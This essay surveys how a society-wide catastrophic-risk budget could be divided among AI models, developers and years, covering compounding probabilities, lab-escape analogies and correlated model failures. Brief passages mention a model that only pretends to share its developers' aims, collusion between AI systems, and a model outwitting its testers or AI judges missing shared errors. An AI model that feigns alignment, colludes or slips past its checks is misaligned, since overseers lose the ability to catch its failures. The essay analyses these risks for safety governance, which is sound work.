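# Allocating a catastrophic risk budget across AI models, developers and time

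## What a catastrophic risk budget is

A catastrophic risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability of a catastrophe over a stated period. Each risky decision uses up part of the budget. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have set numerical limits on accidents for decades, and researchers have more recently applied the practice to AI. Frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, make most of the risky decisions in AI. They decide whether to start a large training run, whether to release the finished model, and with which safeguards. Each developer makes only some of these decisions, but the public bears the combined risk from all of them. To keep that total under the ceiling, someone has to work out what the ceiling implies for each model, developer and year.

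### Tolerance, budget and allocation

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a society, a regulator or a company is willing to accept. It pairs a severity of harm with the highest acceptable probability of that harm over a given period. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The severity here is described in words, which the paper accepts as a stopgap until it can be a number like the probability. The paper would leave the choice of tolerance to regulators acting through democratic procedures, as in American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

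A tolerance becomes a risk budget once activities count against it and use it up. An allocation is the part of the budget that one model, developer, state or year receives. American rules for rocket launches illustrate the difference between a budget and an allocation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the rules used to cap the risk from each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure) at 30 in a million. A single cap of 100 in a million for all three together then replaced the separate caps. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch company could now run more risk from debris if it ran less from toxic gas.

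Fixed allocations are thus stricter than a single limit on their total. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems in operation, also uses fixed allocations, splitting one system's budget among its datasets, hardware and models. A system that exceeds its dataset share counts as out of bounds even if its three risks together fit within the total.

### What counts as a catastrophe

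Insurers use the word "catastrophic" for rare events with losses from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upwards. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurance could absorb AI catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Private markets can hardly insure the larger risks, which the paper calls societal-scale: the collapse of critical infrastructure, disruption of a whole economy, or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category, "intolerable risks", which also includes severe harm to human rights, growing inequality and unwelcome changes in a society's values. Some of these build up without any single event.

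A probability budget requires an event that either happens or does not, so it suits societal-scale events better than slow harms. Slow harms are left out of scope for this reason, not because they matter less.

A budget can also be set in expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes this measure for misuse, so that regulators can compare companies and compare cyberattacks with biological attacks. By this measure, a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths is equal to a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths, because both amount to 10,000 expected deaths. A society that fears the larger event more than a hundred times as much as the smaller one would want a separate limit on the larger event's probability.

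### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold, unlike a tolerance or a budget, is a level of ability in a model at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Company safety policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no company that expressed its tolerance as severity times probability.

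The case for stating the risk itself comes from Koessler and colleagues, who called such limits risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns harm directly, so a company cannot satisfy it by testing for the wrong ability. It can use one unit for different dangers, whereas separate capability thresholds for cyberattack and biology may let through very different amounts of risk without anybody noticing. And a company that fixes its limit in advance finds it harder to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the estimate was acceptable all along. (Careful estimates alone would already help to even out the effort spent on different dangers, as they concede.)

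They weigh this against the poor reliability of the estimates, the unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose technology, and the need to agree on matters such as the value of a life. In 2024 they recommended a compromise. A company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. Day-to-day decisions rest on this level, called a capability threshold, and the risk threshold informs them but doesn't determine them. Practice had changed little by 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues) still described capability thresholds as the usual stand-in for risk.

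### Absolute and marginal risk

Before counting a risk against a budget, one must specify whether it is the absolute or the marginal risk. The absolute risk of an activity is the total probability that it causes harm, regardless of what others do. Its marginal risk is how much it changes the overall probability of harm, relative to a stated baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model's absolute risk of causing a catastrophe is 20 in a million. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, most of the people who would misuse the new one could use the rival's instead, so the marginal risk of releasing it might be only 1 in a million.

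For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer the marginal figure, provided it is stated as an amount rather than a percentage of the baseline. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also point out that there is no agreed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Results measured against these different baselines are not comparable.

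For a budget the choice matters in a particular way. Write P₀ for the probability of catastrophe over the period if developers release none of the models in question, P₁ for the probability if they release only the first, and so on up to Pₙ. Then

Pₙ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁).

Marginal risks therefore add up to the whole increase, as long as each model's baseline contains exactly the models that came before it and someone keeps a running total. The total will be too low if developers also include models they expect rivals to release later. Two developers can then each count the other's upcoming model in their baseline and report almost no marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues feared this outcome, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

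### From one developer's budget to a society's

Campos and colleagues use the word "budget" for the risk a developer may "spend", up to its tolerance, and divide among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that wants a strong programming model, for example, could assign more of the budget to the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaving less for other dangers. The developer then turns each part into two measurable conditions, one on the model's ability and one on the safeguards. In their fictional illustration, a model that solves 60% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench test requires a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Setting any two of tolerance, ability and safeguards determines the third.

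All of this happens inside one company. Yet Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI systems, and their account of the budget doesn't include a way to get from that aggregate to the amount a particular developer may use. Taken literally, a rule that lets every developer use up to society's tolerance lets five developers together create five times the tolerated risk. The risk register they recommend has a similar gap, because it records the risk level of a company's riskiest model, while a budget requires the sum of the risks from all its models.

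The problem extends beyond their framework. Ziosi and colleagues list as one open question how to measure AI risk in a way that shows how it accumulates across the whole industry. They also find that developers' frameworks often omit or leave implicit how to combine separate risks into one judgement, even for a single system.

### A worked example

Suppose a society tolerates a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years. Five developers share this budget, and each releases four models a year. The numbers are illustrative; they serve to make the arithmetic visible and carry no claim about what a society should tolerate or how many models there will be. Over the decade the developers release 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 models. If every model receives the same allocation, each gets

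0.1% ÷ 200 = 0.001 ÷ 200 = 0.000005,

or 5 in a million. The same division gives the allocations at the levels in between.

| Who or what receives the allocation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All developers, ten years | 1,000 in a million (0.1%) |
| All developers, one year | 100 in a million |
| One developer, ten years | 200 in a million |
| One developer, one year | 20 in a million |
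| One model | 5 in a million |

Simple division assumes that all the risk comes from these 200 releases, that the releases deserve equal treatment, and that their probabilities can be added. Adding them is very nearly right for independent risks this small. Each way of dividing the budget makes a different assumption doubtful.

Dividing the budget equally across models is a problem because models differ and their risks may not be independent. A minor update and a model with new abilities would both receive an allowance of 5 in a million, and a developer could gain by combining several advances in one release. Models with a common flaw may also fail together, in which case 200 separate allowances would be a poor description of the danger.

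Dividing the budget among developers means deciding who is entitled to impose risk on everyone else. Five similar companies might naturally receive equal shares, but if a sixth enters the market, giving it a share requires either reducing theirs or increasing the total budget. Any developer may also claim that its restraint would achieve nothing because a rival would release much the same model.

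Risk is hard to assign to a particular year, because a model released in the first year may still be in use in the tenth, and the harm can come long after the release. Koessler and colleagues note that a yearly limit fits the business calendar but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A society must also choose whether to use the budget evenly over time or hold some back for later, more capable models.

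### What the numbers can be used for

No method yet measures catastrophic AI risk as finely as 5 in a million, and a record of safe releases could not establish that figure alone. If each release independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that n releases all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches about 3/p. Supporting a figure of 5 in a million with 95% confidence would therefore take about 600,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. The example has 200 releases. If none of them caused a catastrophe, that would rule out only probabilities above about 1.5% per release, which is 3,000 times the allocation.

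Estimates must therefore come from models of how harm might arise and from expert judgement. Both are weak here because incidents are few, experts understand poorly why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Raman and colleagues warn that for rare or novel catastrophes, such estimates may yield a very broad range of plausible values, when a regulator wants a clear cutoff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds. Even in a scenario where companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the estimated probability of catastrophe was above 5% for each of the 24 risks, more than fifty times the example's 0.1% ceiling. The survey and the example may not define catastrophe the same way or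 cover the same period. But if the experts are even roughly right, the risk already exceeds the entire 0.1% budget.

Even without precise measurement, a budget can test whether separate decisions are consistent with one another. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that releases a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If the figure means percentage points, it is 100 in a million. If all 200 releases in the example did the same, the increases would come to about 2%, twenty times the whole budget, though each may look cautious by itself. The releases could still fit under the ceiling if no more than one such acquisition in twenty led to a catastrophe and nothing else used any of the budget. Specialists in biological weapons can argue about that condition, and a regulator can ask each company whether it believes the condition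 holds.

The test uses the risks that developers say they accept, so it can detect contradictions but not errors that all the developers share. Five developers could submit estimates that are consistent but all too low. Koessler and colleagues expected thresholds to encourage low estimates, since a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low one. They suggested that regulators verify the figures, or that companies ask different assessors to judge different steps on the way to harm, so that no single assessor can steer the result.

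## How small risks add up over many models and years

Dividing the budget by 200 gave each model 5 in a million, on the assumption that small probabilities can be added. The exact rule starts from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n releases all pass safely. It multiplies their separate chances, so it requires independent releases, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

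1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 models carries an independent 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Adding the risks gives np, the number of models times the risk from each, which is 10%. The sum is too high because it double-counts cases in which two releases would both cause a catastrophe. The excess is roughly (np)²/2, which is half a percentage point here but only one in two million when np is 0.1%.

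To go from a total budget B to a limit per model, the same formula is solved for p:

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n).

With B at 0.1% and n at 200, the exact limit is 5.0025 in a million. Simple division gives 5 in a million, which is close enough here but won't be as the total grows.

| Risk per release | Sum over 200 releases | Exact probability of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in a million | 0.1% | 0.09995% |
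| 0.01% | 2% | 1.98% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 200% | 86.6% |

Adding the risks errs on the side of caution, because the sum is never below the true probability. This holds even when failures share a cause, although the multiplication in the exact formula is then no longer valid. In the 0.5% row, a risk of 1 in 200 taken 200 times makes a catastrophe about 63% likely. People often mistakenly assume that a catastrophe is then certain, or that 200 releases are safe. The probability is also about 63% for any other small risk of 1 in n taken n times.

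Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warned that a family of AI models could together exceed a catastrophic risk threshold even if each model stayed below it. Part of her concern was that attackers might combine models that are each safe alone. The formula leaves out such interactions, so even a correct sum of the separate risks can underestimate the total risk if nobody has assessed the models in combination.

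### Releases that carry different risks

When models differ, each has its own probability, and the total becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The budget limits total risk, so a few risky models can outweigh all the others. Suppose 199 of the 200 models in the example each carry a risk of 1 in a million. If the last model carries a risk of 1,000 in a million (0.1%), it uses the whole budget by itself, and the total comes to almost 1,200 in a million. The series exceeds the budget even though the typical release carries only one-fifth of its allocated risk. A regulator therefore needs to find the riskiest releases, and gains little from knowing the median risk.

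### Escapes from pathogen laboratories

Biologists have already argued over this kind of calculation for laboratories that alter bird flu so that it spreads through the air between mammals. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) estimated the danger from this work. American records for 2004 to 2010 listed four infections that high-containment laboratories had failed to detect or report over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. Klotz and Sylvester noted that the true rate is probably higher, because the four infections all came from level 3 laboratories but the 2,044 laboratory-years include other containment levels.

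For a worst case they turned to a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which implied a 2.4% chance of escape per year. Over 100 laboratory-years this compounds to 91%. They multiplied by a 30% chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic and arrived at 27%. This last step understates their own worst case, because it allows for only one escape when 100 laboratory-years at 2.4% would produce more than two on average. Applying the 30% first gives 0.72% per laboratory-year, which compounds to about 51%. (The department behind the Kansas assessment later cut its estimate of an escape over 50 years from about 70% to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee called the new calculation overly optimistic.)

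Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, combined the two steps first, multiplying the 0.2% by a 5% to 60% chance of global spread to get a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Over 100 laboratory-years, the risk is between 1% and 9.5%. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the figures as an illustration and listed reasons the figures might be too high, including better containment than the records reflect and the possibility that a virus adapted to laboratory animals would spread poorly in people.

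Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such experiments, started from the same records as Lipsitch and Inglesby but estimated a risk per laboratory-year about 40 million times lower. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, by almost three for vaccination, and by five for antiviral drugs. For a laboratory of ten people, that came to less than one infection in a million years. He then cut the chance of onward spread 20,000-fold, mostly because treated workers would shed less virus and go into quarantine. This gave one infection with onward spread in 33 billion years.

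The factors with no data behind them are the weakest parts of this chain. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also objected that zero observed infections support only an upper limit on the infection rate, equal to three divided by the years observed. They added that the historical rate already reflects the vaccination and treatment of many workers, so Fouchier had counted those protections twice. In three recent accidents at American government laboratories, staff carried dangerous material out of containment believing it was harmless. The original laboratory's precautions do little to protect people who handle such material elsewhere.

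Fouchier later accepted that the factor of ten needs further analysis. When an estimated probability is this low, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is right, the expected risk is at least 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, about 40,000 times Fouchier's corresponding figure.

Klotz and Fouchier also disagreed about n. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, or 300 laboratory-years. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that "just over a handful" of laboratories did this work.

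| Source of the escape rate | Rate per laboratory-year | Laboratory-years | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official records | 0.2% | 100 | 18% |
| Kansas assessment | 2.4% | 100 | 91% |
| Official records | 0.2% | 300 | 45% |
| Klotz's guess for safer laboratories | 0.02% | 300 | 5.8% |
| Fouchier's estimate | 0.0001% | 300 | 0.03% |

If "just over a handful" means six, the 45% falls to 11%. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Klotz, which put the number at 14 by 2017, the chance of an escape over five years at 15.8%, and the pandemic risk at about 2.5%. Cohen and colleagues also simulated what happens after one worker becomes infected. Without routine testing, an outbreak of 50 or more people followed in 42% of runs, and weekly testing under favourable assumptions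 reduced this to 20%. If a safeguard halves the risk everywhere, the same risk budget can cover about twice as many laboratory-years or AI releases.

### How many releases to count

The number of frontier releases depends on what qualifies as one. A regulator that counts only newly trained models will have fewer releases to budget for than one that also counts updates, smaller versions and changes to the tools a model can use. The more releases it counts, the smaller the share of the risk budget each can receive. With 50 releases over the decade, each could receive 20 in a million, and with 1,000, only 1 in a million.

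Before the decade begins, the regulator must also forecast how many models developers will release. Suppose it allows each model a 5 in a million risk of catastrophe because it expects 20 releases a year, but developers release 30. If every model uses its full allocation, the ten-year budget runs out after six years and eight months.

### Risk that accrues with time

A model in use can cause harm on any day, so for many dangers a rate describes the risk better than a single probability at release. The hazard rate, written h, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To get from a rate to a total, divide T years into k short intervals, each with a probability of hT/k. The chance of passing through all of them is (1 − hT/k)ᵏ, which approaches e^(−hT) as the intervals shrink, where e is about 2.718. The probability of a catastrophe within T years is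 therefore

1 − e^(−hT).

If the rate h changes over the period T, the area under its curve replaces hT. When several models are in use at once and fail independently, their rates add. A budget of 0.1% over ten years corresponds to a constant rate of about 100 in a million per year.

A risk that sounds small for one year can be much larger over several. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the worldwide chance of a pandemic from research on potential pandemic pathogens, including deliberate misuse, at 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Over ten years, the chance is 0.16% to 7.7%.

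Physicists made a more elementary mistake with such a rate before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group used the observed rate of supernovae to bound the risk at 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives the yearly form of this bound, 1 in 500 million.

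The group concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that the group's bound of 1 in 500 million a year does not support this conclusion. If the risk were that high, hT would equal 1 over 500 million years, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%. The bound was only an upper limit, as Kent stressed, and the true risk may well have been zero.

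### Kent's limit for physics experiments

Kent then asked what yearly risk of killing everyone would be acceptable in an experiment. He started from British policy on nuclear waste, which requires operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it falls below 1 in a million a year. An accident might kill about five people, so the policy tolerates around five millionths of an expected death a year. For an experiment that could kill a world population of 6 billion, the same expected loss corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent also counted future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at a time, each lives 100 years, and a billion habitable years remain, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

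The derivation depends on reading the waste rule as a cap on total expected deaths, but the rule can also be read as a cap on the risk to each person. Applied to everyone on Earth, the second reading would allow an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year, which is a billion times Kent's first limit. Kent discussed other objections, and granted that an experiment's benefits might justify a larger risk, though they could not make the risk negligible. He argued against the "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial extinction risk below the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. He said that one danger does not justify imposing another that is avoidable. The test also fails to limit the total risk, since a thousand activities could each pass it and together create a risk of 1 in a million a year.

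Kent also recounts a much looser standard. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have called off the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded 3 in a million. In the example, each of the 200 AI models is allocated a slightly higher risk than that.

### Whether each model replaces the last

If each new model replaces its developer's previous one, releasing models more often doesn't by itself add to the risk from operating them. That risk still grows with every year of operation and every additional developer. Suppose each of the five developers keeps one model in service, with a hazard rate of 20 in a million a year. If each model serves for three months, it uses 5 in a million of the budget, and the 200 models released over ten years use all of it. If each model serves for a year instead, there are 50 models using 20 in a million each, and the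 total is the same.

Other risks come with each new model. A training run can go wrong, or new safeguards can fail when users first encounter them. Retiring the old model doesn't reduce these risks, so they add up with each release.

The objection fails completely for risks that outlast the model's service. Thieves who copied a model's weights still have them after the developer shuts the model down, and someone who learned from it how to make a weapon keeps the knowledge. Suppose each release leaves behind a hazard of just 1 in a million a year that never ends. At 20 releases a year, the combined rate climbs to 200 in a million a year by the end of the decade. With m releases a year, each leaving a rate r, the total over T years is about

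r × m × T²/2,

which here is 0.000001 × 20 × 50, or 0.1%. The whole budget is gone, although each release added only a fifth of its allocation per year. Doubling the period would quadruple the total. And if all releases stopped after ten years, the models already released would add another 0.2% over the following decade, whereas risks that end at retirement would add nothing.

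## What changes when AI models fail for the same reason

The formula for independent releases holds only if one model's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail. AI models have too much in common to meet that condition. Most of today's language models use the same basic neural-network design, the transformer, and learn from much of the same public text. Developers then shape the models' behaviour with similar methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Several developers may also rent computers from the same cloud provider, so a single break-in could expose all their models to theft.

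Safety techniques can share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven. They judged two related techniques, one using AI raters and the other using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. The analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. These three techniques are also the cheapest to apply to current models, which gives every company a reason to rely on them.

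### The range of possible totals

When failures share causes, the total risk depends on how much they overlap. The separate probabilities don't settle this, but they do set limits:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ.

The total can't be lower than the risk from the riskiest model, because that model's failure is enough for a catastrophe. It can't be higher than the sum used so far, which double-counts cases where models fail together. For the example's 200 models at 5 in a million each, the total lies between 5 in a million, if all the models fail in exactly the same circumstances, and 1,000 in a million (0.1%), if no two ever fail together. If the models fail independently, the total is 999.5 in a million, almost the top of the range.

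Adding up the risks is cautious only if each model's figure already includes the danger from flaws it shares with others. Developers might argue that their risks overlap and ask for higher limits. If all 200 models could only fail together, each could carry a risk of 0.1% without exceeding the budget. But if the regulator allowed that limit and the failures turned out to be independent, the total risk would be 18%.

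### A shared flaw and a shared doubt

Models can fail together because they share a flaw. An attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used safety technique could exploit it in many models within a week. Failures can also be correlated because of our uncertainty, even if no accident helps cause another. When every developer relies on one method and nobody knows whether it is safe, we should expect more failures after each failure and fewer after each safe release.

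Take 100 releases with a 1% risk each. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose that the method behind them either is perfectly safe or carries a 2% risk per release, and that both cases seem equally likely. Any single release still has a 1% risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe becomes

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%.

All 100 releases are certain to pass safely if the method is safe, and have a 13% chance of doing so if it is unsafe. If they all pass safely, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the method is unsafe falls from 50% to 0.133 ÷ 1.133, or about 12%. The risk of the next release falls from 1% to 0.23%.

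This works only because a 2% risk would probably have caused a catastrophe within 100 releases. The risks in the example's budget are too small for that. Suppose the 200 models carry either no risk or a risk of 10 in a million each, and that we again consider both equally likely. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the bad case only from 50% to 49.95%.

Survival is also weak evidence of safety once capabilities change. Suppose a safety method might have a defect that appears only when a model can outwit its testers. A hundred weaker models would pass whether or not the method had this defect, so their record would leave the credence in the bad case at 50%. Dung and Mai give a reason to expect something like this from RLHF, since people can't accurately rate work far beyond their own skill.

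### One failure or many

Correlated failures happen in clusters. In each row of this table, each of the 200 models has a 5 in a million risk of failing catastrophically, so the expected number of failures is 0.001.

| How the models' risks are related | Chance that at least one fails | Average number that fail, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 999.5 in a million | 1.0 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared method is unsafe, with a 0.5% risk per model if it is | 633 in a million | 1.6 |
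| All fail together or none does | 5 in a million | 200 |

If one failure would already kill everyone, only the middle column matters, and correlation reduces the risk. Clusters of failures matter more when a society could cope with one failure but not with several. Suppose hospitals and banks depend on five models, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and can switch to another if theirs fails. The chance of losing all five is 1 in 10 billion if failures are independent and 1% if they are perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation also lowers the chance of at least one failure from 4.9% to 1%.

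Layers of protection around a single model can also fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm requires all ten to fail. The chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. Correlation between safeguards therefore makes each release riskier, even though correlation between releases can lower the total risk for a given risk per release.

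### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers encountered this problem in backup equipment. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for the same reason, which can cause a backup to fail even if it looks adequate on paper. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor study. Watson and Edwards (1979) examined cases from the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that design and maintenance errors were the main causes.

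The simplest model uses a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each component fails with probability Q, shared causes account for βQ and individual faults for (1 − β)Q. The model treats a shared cause as disabling every component in the group. For three safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs,

P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

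PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, leaves out the last term, because several individual faults rarely coincide.

Suppose someone is certain to attempt a catastrophic attack with a model, and each of its three safeguards has a 1.7% chance of failing to stop the attempt. If the safeguards fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability 0.017³, or about 5 in a million, which is the model's allocation in the example. If one failure in ten comes from a cause shared by all three (β = 10%), the probability rises to 0.17%, which is about 340 times the allocation and more than the whole society's budget for the decade. At a β of 1%, it is still 35 times the allocation. Keeping the probability of a shared failure below 5 in a million would require a β under 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,400.

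The difficult steps are deciding which components to group together and estimating β. Guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups components with similar purposes, manufacturers, maintenance or surroundings. It warns that uncertainty here can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause risk. It also covers causes that affect several reactor units, the nearest parallel to a flaw shared by several AI developers. For AI, any estimate of β would currently be little more than a guess. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that none of the main safety efforts it reviewed was modelling or tracking correlated failures across populations of AI agents, and it estimated that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

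### Experiments on shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes in ordinary tasks. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models picked the same wrong option. On Helm, a public leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models that shared a company or an architecture agreed more often, by roughly 2 to 8 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

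Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

κ measures how far two models' agreement exceeds what would be expected of independent models with the same accuracies, so it is zero for independent models. One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. A developer that uses one model to check another may therefore miss the errors that both make.

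Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hard questions and pass the easy ones. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the baseline in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make a question look hard. They showed this effect with forty programs of one type that predict people's incomes. The programs seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, and their correlation appeared only when other types were added to the comparison. For the language models on Helm, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agreement came from question difficulty or shared blind spots.

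AI models may fail together because they share a component or because the problem is hard for every model. A risk budget must count joint failures in either case. Buying models from different developers could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that differ more share fewer errors. They collected five answers per question from 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how often pairs gave the same wrong answer. To estimate how different two models were, they compressed the models' answers to unrelated prompts together and measured how much structure the texts shared. Excess agreement on errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the most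 different. The chance baseline accounted for tempting wrong answers, but not fully for question difficulty. The study was observational and didn't test whether choosing diverse models makes a group more reliable.

Using models from different developers does not reliably provide this kind of diversity. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Google Gemma judge and an Alibaba Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

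The loss from correlation can be stated as an effective number of independent models. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, but forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no flaw. If 70% is the best possible forecast and the event doesn't happen, everyone who made that forecast is off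 by the same amount.

### Programs with the same bug

Software offers a clearer case of a common cause, because engineers can inspect the programs and find it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They kept 48 programs that had passed a screening test and ran each on a million random inputs. The programs were written in three programming languages with models from several companies.

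At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared across languages and companies' tools.

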